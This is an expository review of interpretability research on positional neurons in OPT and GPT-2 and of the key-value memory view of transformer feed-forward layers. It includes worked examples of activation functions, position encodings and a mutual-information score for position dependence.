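# Positional neurons in transformer language models and the key-value memory view of feed-forward layers

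## Feed-forward neurons and how a transformer receives position

A positional neuron is a unit in a language model that switches on or off depending on a word's position in the text, largely or entirely regardless of which word it is. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, described such neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta, and argued that they fit badly with a common view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. Judging that argument requires knowing what a neuron computes and how information about position can reach it.

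### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, leaving common words whole and splitting rarer ones into pieces. A language model takes a sequence of these tokens, the context, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. This section covers decoder-only transformers, the design used by GPT-2, OPT, Llama and most of their successors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes each token's embedding as one row of an embedding matrix, a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is typically a thousand or more.

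This vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to the stream, and later layers work from the new total. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

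Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel, computes a query vector for the token at position *i* and a key vector for each token it might draw information from. The inner product of the query and each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to mix the tokens' transformed vectors and adds the result to stream *i*. A causal mask allows a token to attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model in training could attend to the token it is supposed to predict. The mask also means that a token near the start of the context has fewer tokens to attend to than one near the end.

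The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. After the last block, an output matrix (the unembedding) turns the final vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so researchers can multiply any single contribution by the output matrix to see which tokens' scores it directly raises, a method that much of the research on neurons depends on.

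### What one neuron does

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, leaving out bias terms, as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector, K and V are the two weight matrices, kᵢ and vᵢ are their *i*-th rows, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Each term of the sum is one neuron, with key kᵢ and value vᵢ. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. The neuron's activation is f applied to the inner product of x and its key, and this number scales its value. The layer sums the scaled values of all its neurons and adds the total to the residual stream.

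In many models f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron in a two-dimensional example has the key (1, −1). For x = (2, 1) the inner product is 1, so the neuron adds its value once. For x = (5, 1) the inner product is 4, so it adds four times its value. For x = (1, 2) the inner product is −1, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the neuron adds nothing. In GPT-2 and OPT each neuron also has a bias, a trained constant that shifts the inner product before f applies. A large negative bias keeps a neuron off for all but a few inputs. Llama and some other recent models have no bias terms.

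OPT uses ReLU, so Voita and colleagues could define "active" as non-zero. In the 16-layer ReLU model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The names "key" and "value" reflect the key-value memory view, Geva and colleagues' proposal that each key responds to patterns in the text and each value encodes which tokens are likely to follow.

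With other choices of f, it is less clear when a neuron is "active". GELU, the function in GPT-2, gives small negative numbers for moderately negative inputs where ReLU gives exactly zero, so a researcher has to decide how far from zero counts as on. Gated units multiply a nonlinear function of one inner product by a second inner product. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its value in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

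Gated units have largely displaced the older activation functions. *Prox* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU, the most popular gated unit. One way to recover an on/off reading, used by Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, is to count each gated neuron as two, one for each sign, and treat only the 50 or so largest activations in a layer as on. This criterion is much stricter than "non-zero", so counts of active neurons under the two definitions are not comparable.

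### Why look at single neurons

An individual neuron may not mean anything. A layer could in principle spread every concept over thousands of neurons, which would make the activity of any one of them uninformative.

The nonlinearity f gives some reason to expect training to align meaningful features with individual neurons. Ferrando and colleagues explain this by imagining a layer without f, whose output is x·W₁·W₂. One could apply any rotation O to the hidden vector x·W₁ and undo it in W₂ without changing the output, so the individual hidden coordinates would be arbitrary. With f acting on each coordinate separately, rotating before f is not the same as rotating after it, so the rotation can no longer be undone in W₂.

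By the same reasoning, individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no particular meaning, since no such function acts on the stream. In practice, they do show some special alignment. Anthropic researchers provisionally traced this to Adam, an optimizer commonly used in training, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The theoretical argument therefore suggests what training favours, but it can be wrong about a real model.

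Neurons line up with features only partly. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared copies of GPT-2 trained from five different random starting points and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every copy. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, a little over 1%, beat the baseline by the margin they had chosen. They concede that no principled threshold exists, so the exact share is only a rough guide. The neurons that passed usually had clear interpretations, and some responded to absolute position.

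More recent work gives stronger support for treating neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of components that reproduces its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of neurons they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the feed-forward layers' outputs, where no nonlinearity favours one coordinate over another. This is roughly what we would expect from the rotation argument. With a better method for ranking components, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

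Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give an even smaller example from the same model. Six neurons, spread over six layers, promote words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", switching off these six changed the probability of the model's top choice, which had averaged 0.57, by an average of 0.42. Keeping only these six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, plus four that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, changed it by just 0.08. Across a broad sample of text, however, small groups like this could explain the contribution of even one layer on only 10.3% of prompts.

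Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using a few active units at a time. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but clearly harder when judged over their whole range of activity. The OPT survey counts every non-zero activation, so it covers the whole range, where a neuron's several roles are most likely to be mixed together. A neuron that still follows position cleanly under that definition is therefore rather striking.

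### How position gets in

The formula for the feed-forward layer has no position term, and the layer applies the same keys and values to every token. A neuron's activation can therefore depend on position only if the vector x already encodes it.

Attention does not automatically supply position information either. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that shuffling the input tokens of an attention layer with no mask and no position signal produces the same output vectors in the shuffled order. Such a layer cannot distinguish "the man bit the dog" from "the dog bit the man". Designers have therefore usually given the model an explicit position signal, which can describe either of two quantities.

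Absolute position is a token's index counted from the start of the context. Relative position is the distance between two tokens. If each word in the phrase "dog that often barks" is one token and "dog" is token 7, then "barks" is token 10. Adding a 100-token preface changes their absolute positions to 107 and 110, but "dog" is still three tokens before "barks". Grammar depends mostly on relative position, and it is not obvious why absolute position would be useful to a model.

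A model with **learned absolute embeddings** stores a table with one trained vector per index, and adds the vector for index *i* to the embedding of the token at that position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives GPT-2 as an example, and OPT works in the same way. The table has a finite length (OPT's contexts run to 2,048 tokens), and as Li notes, nothing in its structure requires neighbouring indices to have similar vectors. Any similarity comes from training. Importantly for neurons, the index is already present in the residual stream before the first layer.

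**Rotary encoding**, usually abbreviated RoPE, leaves the residual stream alone and acts inside attention. It divides each query and each key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's index. If a query q stands at position m and a key k at position n, and the angle per position is θ, then the score becomes

(R(mθ)q)·(R(nθ)k) = q·R((n−m)θ)k

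where R(φ) is a rotation by the angle φ. Only the difference n−m survives. With θ = 0.1 radians, the query for "barks" at position 10 turns by 1.0 and the key for "dog" at position 7 turns by 0.7, a difference of 0.3. After the preface the angles are 11.0 and 10.7, and the difference is the same. Different pairs of coordinates turn at different speeds, so that some separate adjacent tokens sharply and others change only over long distances. The vectors that attention actually mixes into the stream usually receive no rotation. A neuron in a rotary model thus gets no direct statement of its token's index, although the rest of the network may still work it out.

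Most current open models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, use rotary encoding, though less uniformly than a few years ago. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a trend towards varying the encoding from layer to layer. For instance, SmolLM3 and Command R7B have one layer with no positional encoding for every three that use rotary encoding.

The remaining option is **no encoding at all**. The model can still get information about order from the causal mask, which limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. The first token can attend to only one vector and the tenth to ten, and later layers can use this difference to estimate position. Voita and colleagues cite earlier work by Haviv and colleagues in which models trained without any encoding still learned positional information. Large models rarely omit the encoding entirely. According to Sebastian Raschka,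 who writes comparisons of model designs, recent ones mostly drop it in selected layers and keep rotation in the others. *ConvPE* (2026) cites the Chinese model Kimi K3, which has no encoding in its global-attention layers, where a token can attend to the entire preceding context.

### The question

Suppose a neuron fires at positions 200 to 400 in every text, whether it is an encyclopedia article or computer code. On the key-value memory view, the neuron's key should respond to some pattern in the text, and its value should favour the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. But these texts may have nothing in common at those positions except the index, and it is hard to think of a word that is especially likely to come 300 tokens into a document on any subject. It is therefore unclear what pattern and continuation the neuron would store.

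## The key-value memory view and the experiments behind it

The key-value memory view started from a resemblance between two formulas. A neural memory, a component that predates the transformer, stores a list of keys and values. It compares an input x with every key, applies softmax to the scores, and uses the resulting weights to average the values:

memory(x) = softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

As Geva and colleagues pointed out, putting ReLU in place of softmax turns this into the formula for a feed-forward layer.

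Using ReLU instead of softmax changes how the memories interact. Suppose three keys give the scores 2, 1 and −2. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and if the first score rises, the other two weights must fall. ReLU gives 2, 1 and 0, and each weight depends only on its own key's score. A feed-forward layer can therefore draw on hundreds of memories without any of them reducing the weight of the others, or it can draw on none.

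Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, had already noticed the likeness and built a model around it. They removed the feed-forward layers and gave the attention heads extra key-value pairs to attend to, alongside the context tokens. These pairs are the same for every text and have no position encoding. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, the new model, with 114 million parameters, matched a more conventional one with 209 million. In a separate test, a version without the extra pairs performed poorly. A version that kept separate feed-forward layers and only replaced ReLU with softmax also worked less well than the merged design.

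Geva and colleagues accepted that this redesign works but argued that it reveals little about the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer. If those layers are memories, researchers should be able to find out what they store by examining a trained model.

### Three claims under one name

The key-value memory view combines three claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

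The formal claim is that a feed-forward layer outputs a sum of values, each weighted by how strongly the input matches a key. This is true of any layer with two matrices and a function like ReLU between them, even one with random weights, so no finding about what neurons respond to could refute it.

According to the key-value memory view, each key responds to a pattern in the text that a person could recognize, such as a phrase or a topic. This could easily have been false, because a neuron might respond to inputs with nothing in common, or to something other than the text.

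In the key-value memory view, each value encodes which tokens are likely to follow its key's pattern. One can turn any vector of the right length into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so this claim is informative only if the value's distribution fits the pattern that activates the key.

The formula alone does not establish that a key detects a learned pattern, but the two claims are easy to confuse. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of how models do arithmetic, introduces the feed-forward layer with the same formula and then describes the key as measuring how well the input matches a "learned pattern". When Voita and colleagues argue that positional neurons do not fit the key-value memory view, they object to the claims about keys and values that Geva and colleagues tested, rather than to the formula.

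### What makes a key fire

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model from Baevski and Auli (2018), *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*. It has 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer, for a total of 160 of the model's 65,536 keys.

They then computed each key's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. A prefix is the sentence up to a given word, so "The train left early" has four, from "The" to the whole sentence. For each key, they gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activations to a graduate student in language processing. The student described the patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each as shallow (such as a recurring phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

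The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns. Geva and colleagues print only one example in full, a key from layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", sometimes as a verb (pressing a button) and sometimes as a noun (talking to the press). Another prefix ends in "news", and the remaining three fit neither pattern.

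In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the prefixes often shared their last word. Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards. For example, one key in layer 16 responded to passages that were about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

A second test supports this difference between lower and upper layers. Geva and colleagues took 1,600 keys, 100 per layer, and the 50 prefixes that activated each key most. They deleted the first token, the last token or a random token from each prefix and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token had the largest effect, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. We would expect this if keys in the lower layers mostly match the latest word or phrase and keys in the upper layers respond to what the whole prefix is about.

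Every key had a pattern, and Geva and colleagues reasoned that three prefixes out of 25 would be unlikely to share one by chance. That seems safe for a specific word like "press" but less so for a loose topic, especially in an encyclopedia with thousands of articles on sport and films. They did not have students annotate random prefixes for comparison, and only one student judged each key. The result may also depend on the model and the judge. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found no clear pattern for 36 of 50 neurons from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

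### What a value predicts

To find out which tokens each value v favours, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output matrix E and applied softmax:

p = softmax(v·E)

The exact probabilities do not mean much, because the neuron's activation rescales v differently for each input. But rescaling by a positive number does not change the order of the tokens, so the top-ranked token for each value is still meaningful.

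For every neuron, they compared the value's top-ranked token with the token that came next after the key's top prefix. If the claim about values is right, the two tokens should often match. In layers 1 to 10 the tokens almost never matched. The match rate rose from layer 11 onward and reached 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the vocabulary of roughly 270,000.

This baseline is easy to beat because some words are far more common than others. "The" makes up around one word in twenty of ordinary English, so a value that always favoured "the" would do about as well as the best layers did. A more informative test would have paired each key with another neuron's value and measured how far the agreement dropped.

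The individual examples are more persuasive than the average. Geva and colleagues selected the 100 values whose top token had the highest probability, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16, and checked each against its key's top 50 prefixes. For one value in layer 15, the top token was "part", which was the next word after 92% of its key's prefixes, including one that ends "owing in large". For another, the top token was "each", which came next 68% of the time. These neurons do look like stored pairs of a pattern and its continuation. For 46 of the 100 values, the top token was the next word after at least one of the 50 prefixes. This criterion is lenient, since a value with the top token "jail" met it with only two matching prefixes (4%). The other 54 values had no matches, even though all 100 were selected for the high probability of their top token.

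The near-zero agreement in the lower layers could mean either that the values there do not encode next tokens, or that they do so in a form the output matrix cannot decode. Geva and colleagues described the assumption that all layers share one embedding space as naive. Decoding vectors with the output matrix has nevertheless become a standard method. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends it for neurons, attention heads and whole residual vectors, and lists the same assumption as the method's main limitation.

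### How the values combine

Even where a single value predicts a token, the layer may predict a different one. Suppose two neurons are active. One value gives "river" a score of 3 and "lake" a score of 2, and the other gives "sea" a score of 3 and "lake" a score of 2. If all other scores are zero, "lake" has the highest total, 4, although neither value gave it the highest score.

A layer's top-scoring token is usually not the top-scoring token of any of its values. Geva and colleagues tested this on 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set, and it held at least 68% of the time in every layer.

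Something similar happens when a feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream. The stream's top prediction usually stays the same. When it changes, it rarely becomes the layer's top prediction, and most often becomes a third token that was the top prediction of neither the stream nor the layer. Geva and colleagues suggested that the layer may veto the stream's current prediction, so that another candidate replaces it.

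So a value is at most one of hundreds of contributions to the final prediction. This is compatible with the claim about values, but it makes the claim harder to test on any one neuron, because a value can influence the prediction even when the model doesn't predict the token that the value promotes most.

### What the design could not show

These experiments were unlikely to reveal a positional neuron, even though the model had access to absolute position. Baevski and Auli added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines, different for each position, to the token embeddings at the input. They trained on blocks of 512 consecutive tokens, or 3,072 for their best result, so training included positions far into a text.

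Geva and colleagues cut the text into sentences to make annotation simpler. Sentences are rarely longer than a few dozen words, so the prefixes covered only the earliest positions. A neuron that fires only between positions 200 and 400 would have stayed at zero. It would still have had 25 "top" prefixes, because the ranking used the inner product before ReLU, which differs between inputs even when ReLU sets every value to zero. A student might then have found a pattern in prefixes that never activated the neuron.

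The top prefixes of a neuron that fires only on the first few tokens would all be very short. An attentive student might have noticed this, but the task was to find repeated wording or topics, and the labels were "shallow" and "semantic". Short openings like "In the" and "It was" repeat often enough to be mistaken for a shallow pattern.

The top 25 prefixes are also a tiny fraction of those that activate a neuron. The training text has about 100 million words and about as many prefixes. A typical prefix activated at least a tenth of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron would have fired on at least 10 million prefixes. The students saw at most one in 400,000 of these. A neuron's top prefixes could share a clear textual pattern even if its activation on the rest depended mostly on position.

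The token-removal test does not help identify positional neurons either. Deleting any one token, whether the first, the last or one in between, makes the prefix end one position earlier. This shift is the same in all three conditions, and it would hardly affect a neuron that responds to a range of hundreds of positions.

The experiments did not include a table of how often each neuron fires at each position, though there were some hints that one might have been useful. In the cases where a single value did agree with its layer's prediction, 43% of the prefixes had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues took this to mean that individual neurons store very common openings. That may well be right, but a short prefix also ends at an early position, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of a common opening from the effect of position.

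### From next tokens to concepts and facts

A follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, changed the claim about values. It starts by working out how one neuron affects the probability of a token w. Let e be the row for w in the output matrix, and m the neuron's activation. Adding m·v to the residual vector x gives

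p(w) ∝ exp(e·x) · exp(m·(e·v))

The neuron thus multiplies the token's unnormalized probability by exp(m·(e·v)). The product e·v is fixed after training, so only m depends on the input. If e·v is 0.5 for one token and −0.5 for another, an activation of 2 multiplies the first token's unnormalized probability by 2.7 and the second's by 0.37, which raises the odds of the first relative to the second by a factor of about 7.4. This calculation estimates only the neuron's direct effect, since it leaves out normalization and anything that later layers do with the changed vector.

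Annotators then looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for ten values from each layer, in both the WikiText model and the 12-layer GPT-2, and searched for concepts shared by at least four tokens. One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom". This time there was a proper control, namely random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones:

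| Model | Top tokens that fit a concept, real values | Top tokens that fit a concept, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

Concepts appeared in all layers, including the lower ones where the first study had found almost no agreement with the next token. This suggests that the output matrix can decode lower-layer values after all, at least partly, but that these values do not single out one next token. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues concluded that values represent general concepts rather than specific tokens. This claim is weaker than the original one and covers only values, since the annotators did not look at what activates the matching keys. For example, a value that favours drinks is easy to interpret even if its neuron does not fire in passages about cafés.

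The new study also did not support the idea of a veto. The layer's ten most influential neurons gave scores averaging close to zero to tokens that lost first place, which suggests that these tokens mostly lost because others rose. Voita and colleagues later did find active suppression in OPT, where over 80% of the neurons that detect particular tokens have values that point away from those same tokens. A neuron that fires on "school", for example, promotes "girl" and "district" but suppresses "school" itself. Earlier work had looked only at the top-ranked tokens, where this suppression does not show.

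Geva, Caciularu and colleagues found that a small group of similar values, 1.7% of those in GPT-2 and 1.1% in the WikiText model, caused the most extreme changes in scores. These values were active mostly when the input had three tokens or fewer, or when the next token was easy to guess. The researchers proposed that the group handles "easy" predictions, again without separating short inputs from early positions.

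The best evidence that the projections mean something comes from an intervention. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues chose ten GPT-2 values that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model also got worse at predicting text, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they chose the ten values with an automatic toxicity rating instead of by hand, toxicity fell only to 52.7%, so the effect depends a lot on the choice of values.

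In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used the view to look for stored facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, and kept the neurons that mattered across many wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Rewriting their values to favour a different answer made that answer the model's first choice in 34.4% of attempts, compared with none for random neurons. The neurons matter for the facts, but the edits failed about two times in three, which suggests that the facts are also stored elsewhere.

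Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had much more success by targeting a whole layer instead of single neurons. They first added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored parts of the network one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token was especially effective. They then inserted new facts by editing the second weight matrix of one such layer. They tested the method on a benchmark of false facts, with a score that combines success at changing the edited fact, carrying the change over to paraphrases and leaving related facts alone. Their method scored 89.2 out of 100, compared with 35.6 for the method of Dai and colleagues.

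Meng and colleagues also speak of keys and values, but their key is the whole pattern of activation across a layer's neurons, and their value is the layer's entire output for that pattern. They point out that this departs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues. Their results are good evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, but a layer could store facts in this way even if many of its individual neurons matched no textual pattern.

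## Surveys of neuron activations in OPT and GPT-2

Voita and colleagues came across positional neurons while counting "dead" neurons, which never fire, in OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens through the models, from sources that included Wikipedia, Reddit, court documents, parliamentary debates, medical abstracts and code. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. Some other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever kind of text it was.

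A neuron that fires only at the first five positions of a 2,048-token text is on for 0.24% of tokens, and a neuron that responds to one uncommon word could have the same overall firing rate. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a separate firing rate for each position. Voita and colleagues collected these rates for the whole OPT family. The method needs no training, only a record of whether each neuron fires at each token. They loaded one layer at a time, so they could run even the 66-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

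### Measuring dependence on position

This survey used only texts that fill OPT's whole context of 2,048 tokens, taken from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics (a collection of maths problems) and Codeparrot (computer code), so every position has the same mix of sources. If the sample had included short texts, the late positions would have come only from the kinds of document that run long, and a neuron that responds to code might have seemed to respond to late positions.

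Let f(pos) be a neuron's activation frequency at a position, meaning the share of texts in which it is on there, and let F be the average of f over all positions. If the neuron ignores position, f(pos) stays close to F everywhere. Voita and colleagues measured the departure from this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(act, pos) = Σ_act Σ_pos p(pos) · p(act | pos) · log [ p(act | pos) / p(act) ]

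Here "act" is either on or off. All positions occur equally often, so p(pos) is 1/T, where T is 2,048. (The appendix of the 2023 version has 1/p(pos) in place of p(pos), a misprint that Voita and colleagues corrected in the 2024 version.) Writing out the two cases gives

I = (1/T) · Σ_pos [ f(pos) · log( f(pos)/F ) + (1 − f(pos)) · log( (1 − f(pos))/(1 − F) ) ]

They classified a neuron as positional if this score was above 0.05, but did not specify the base of the logarithm. The examples below use natural logarithms. In base 2, every score would be about 1.44 times as high.

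A neuron that is on at all of the first 1,024 positions and off at the rest has an F of 0.5. The bracket is ln(1/0.5), or 0.693, in the first half, where f is 1, and has the same value in the second half, where f is 0. The average is therefore 0.693, the highest score any on/off neuron can get.

A neuron that fires in 34% of texts at each position in the first half and in 66% at each position in the second also has an F of 0.5. In the first half, the bracketed term is 0.34 · ln(0.68) + 0.66 · ln(1.32) = −0.131 + 0.183 = 0.052. It has the same value in the second half, so the neuron scores 0.052 and passes.

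A neuron that is on at the first five positions in every text and nowhere else has an F of 5/2,048, or 0.00244. The bracket is 6.02 at each of those five positions but only 0.00244 at each of the other 2,043. The average is 0.017, so this neuron fails.

| Firing pattern over 2,048 positions | Score | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| On at exactly half the positions, in every text | 0.693 | Yes |
| Off in the first half, on in 50% of texts in the second | 0.216 | Yes |
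| Frequency rises steadily from 20% to 80% | 0.062 | Yes |
| 34% in one half, 66% in the other | 0.052 | Yes |
| On at the first 18 positions only | 0.0504 | Barely |
| On at the first 5 positions only | 0.017 | No |
| On at the first position only | 0.004 | No |

### What the threshold includes and misses

Voita and colleagues describe the neurons above the threshold as depending on position rather than content, but only to a certain extent. That qualification matters for the neuron that fires 34% of the time in one half of the text and 66% in the other. Knowing which half a token came from would let someone guess the neuron's state correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. Most of the variation is still unexplained, and the obvious remaining source is the content of the text.

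The five-position neuron has the opposite problem. It fails even though position completely determines its state, because its score cannot exceed its total uncertainty, −F · ln(F) − (1 − F) · ln(1 − F), which is tiny for a neuron that is almost always off. Any neuron that fires on less than about 0.9% of tokens fails, no matter how strictly it follows position, so a neuron that marks the start of the context has to cover about 18 positions to pass.

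So the threshold probably excludes many of the neurons that prompted the survey. It probably also excludes more neurons in some layers than in others. In OPT, the early layers with the most dead neurons are also where the remaining neurons fire most rarely, so a positional neuron there is less likely to pass.

One remedy would be to divide each score by the neuron's total uncertainty. The five-position neuron would then score the maximum of 1, and the 34%/66% neuron would score 0.075. Voita and colleagues do not report this version, so the counts in their survey mix neurons whose activation depends almost entirely on position with neurons that are only modestly more active in one part of the context.

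The neurons that pass are unlikely to have passed by chance. With N texts, a neuron that ignores position will get a score of about 1/(2N) from sampling noise. This part of the study used just over 5 million tokens, enough for about 2,400 full-length texts. Even if the position test used only a tenth of them, the chance score would be around 0.002, far below the threshold of 0.05.

### Four shapes

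Mutual information does not depend on the order of positions. It has a value of 0.693 both for a neuron that is on for the first 1,024 positions and for one that switches between on and off every 128 positions. Plotting activation frequency against position shows the difference. Voita and colleagues did this for every neuron that passed and sorted the curves into four types.

**Oscillatory** neurons switch on and off repeatedly as position increases. A strongly oscillatory neuron is on at every position within certain ranges and off at all others, whatever the text.

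Neurons with **both extremes** have an activation frequency that reaches 0 in some stretch of the context and 1 in another, without oscillating. Usually the neuron is on before a single cut-off position and off after it, or the reverse.

Neurons with **one extreme** reach an activation frequency of 0 or 1, but not both. For example, a neuron might never fire before position 500, whatever the text, and then fire in some texts but not others.

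The **other** neurons have a frequency that changes with position without staying at 0 or 1 anywhere. They tend to have the lowest scores.

Each type has a strong and a weak form. For the first three, the frequency in the relevant ranges is exactly 0 or 1 in the strong form and close to it in the weak form. For the "other" type, the forms differ in whether neighbouring positions have similar frequencies, which makes the plotted curve thin instead of thick. Voita and colleagues define the types with descriptions and sample plots, and give no numerical rule for what counts as an oscillation or as close to 1, so another team could reproduce the scores exactly but might sort the neurons a little differently.

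### Ten neurons that cover the context

The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong oscillatory neurons that are active over similar sets of position ranges, with each set shifted along the context by a different amount. At every position, at least one of the ten is active, and removing any one of them would leave some positions with none.

A smaller example shows why such an arrangement could be useful. Imagine three neurons, each on for three positions out of every six:

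| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| Neuron B | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| Neuron C | on | off | off | off | on | on |

Neuron A alone narrows the position to three possibilities. All three neurons together identify it exactly, because each column is different. The pattern repeats from position 7, so positions 1 and 7 look the same, but a fourth neuron that switches off after position 6 would separate them. Voita and colleagues think the smaller OPT models compute absolute position in roughly this way. The oscillatory neurons give fine detail, and neurons with a single cut-off indicate the broader region.

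The survey by Voita and colleagues records only when neurons fire, so it cannot show whether any later layer uses this code. Covering the whole context is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because ten unrelated neurons, each active at a random half of the positions, would together miss only about one position in 1,024. The regular spacing is much harder to explain by chance. Voita and colleagues describe this arrangement in only one layer of one model, so we don't know how common it is.

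### Where in the network they appear

In OPT models, positional activity rises and falls twice from the lower layers to the upper ones, once within roughly the first third of the layers and again over the rest. The prominent types of neuron can differ between the two stages. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, neurons with both extremes are prominent in the first stage and oscillatory neurons in the second. The patterns are generally weaker in the second stage.

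The first stage coincides with the layers that contain the dead neurons and the neurons that detect particular tokens or short phrases. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model first uses position locally, to help detect such phrases, and later more broadly, to use long contexts. The local part is somewhat plausible because OPT has no built-in signal for relative position, so it has to compare two absolute positions to find the previous token. But the input embedding already provides the absolute position, and it isn't obvious why detecting a phrase would require a neuron that fires from position 200 to position 400. The only evidence for the suggestion is that the positional neurons occur at similar depths to the token and phrase detectors.

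The 350-million-parameter OPT model has positional neurons but no dead neurons, and its neurons do not specialize in a few tokens as they do in the other models. Whatever produces dead neurons and token detectors in the rest of the family therefore does not seem necessary for positional neurons. This model also differs in where it applies layer normalization, which rescales a vector so that its numbers have a standard mean and spread. Most of the models apply it before each attention and feed-forward layer, but this one applies it afterwards. The role of normalization remains a guess, because this is a single model and Voita and colleagues did not train a matched pair that differed only in where the normalization goes.

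### The same search in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the position test when they compared separately trained copies of GPT-2. They too found neurons that respond to absolute position in various patterns, mostly in the first three layers.

GPT-2 uses GELU, so "non-zero" no longer works as a definition of "on". A natural substitute is to count a neuron as on when its activation is above zero, because GELU gives a positive output exactly when its input is positive, which is also when ReLU gives a non-zero output. Gurnee and colleagues define activation frequency this way elsewhere in their study, but they do not describe how they handled the position test, and they give no threshold or count of position neurons. They report that their results are similar to those for OPT, and one has to take this as a statement about the shapes of the curves.

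Counts would be difficult to compare in any case, because the score depends on context length. GPT-2 takes at most 1,024 tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues used contexts of 512 for their other measurements. The neuron that fires only at the first five positions scores 0.017 in a 2,048-token context but 0.055 in a 512-token one, so the same behaviour would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

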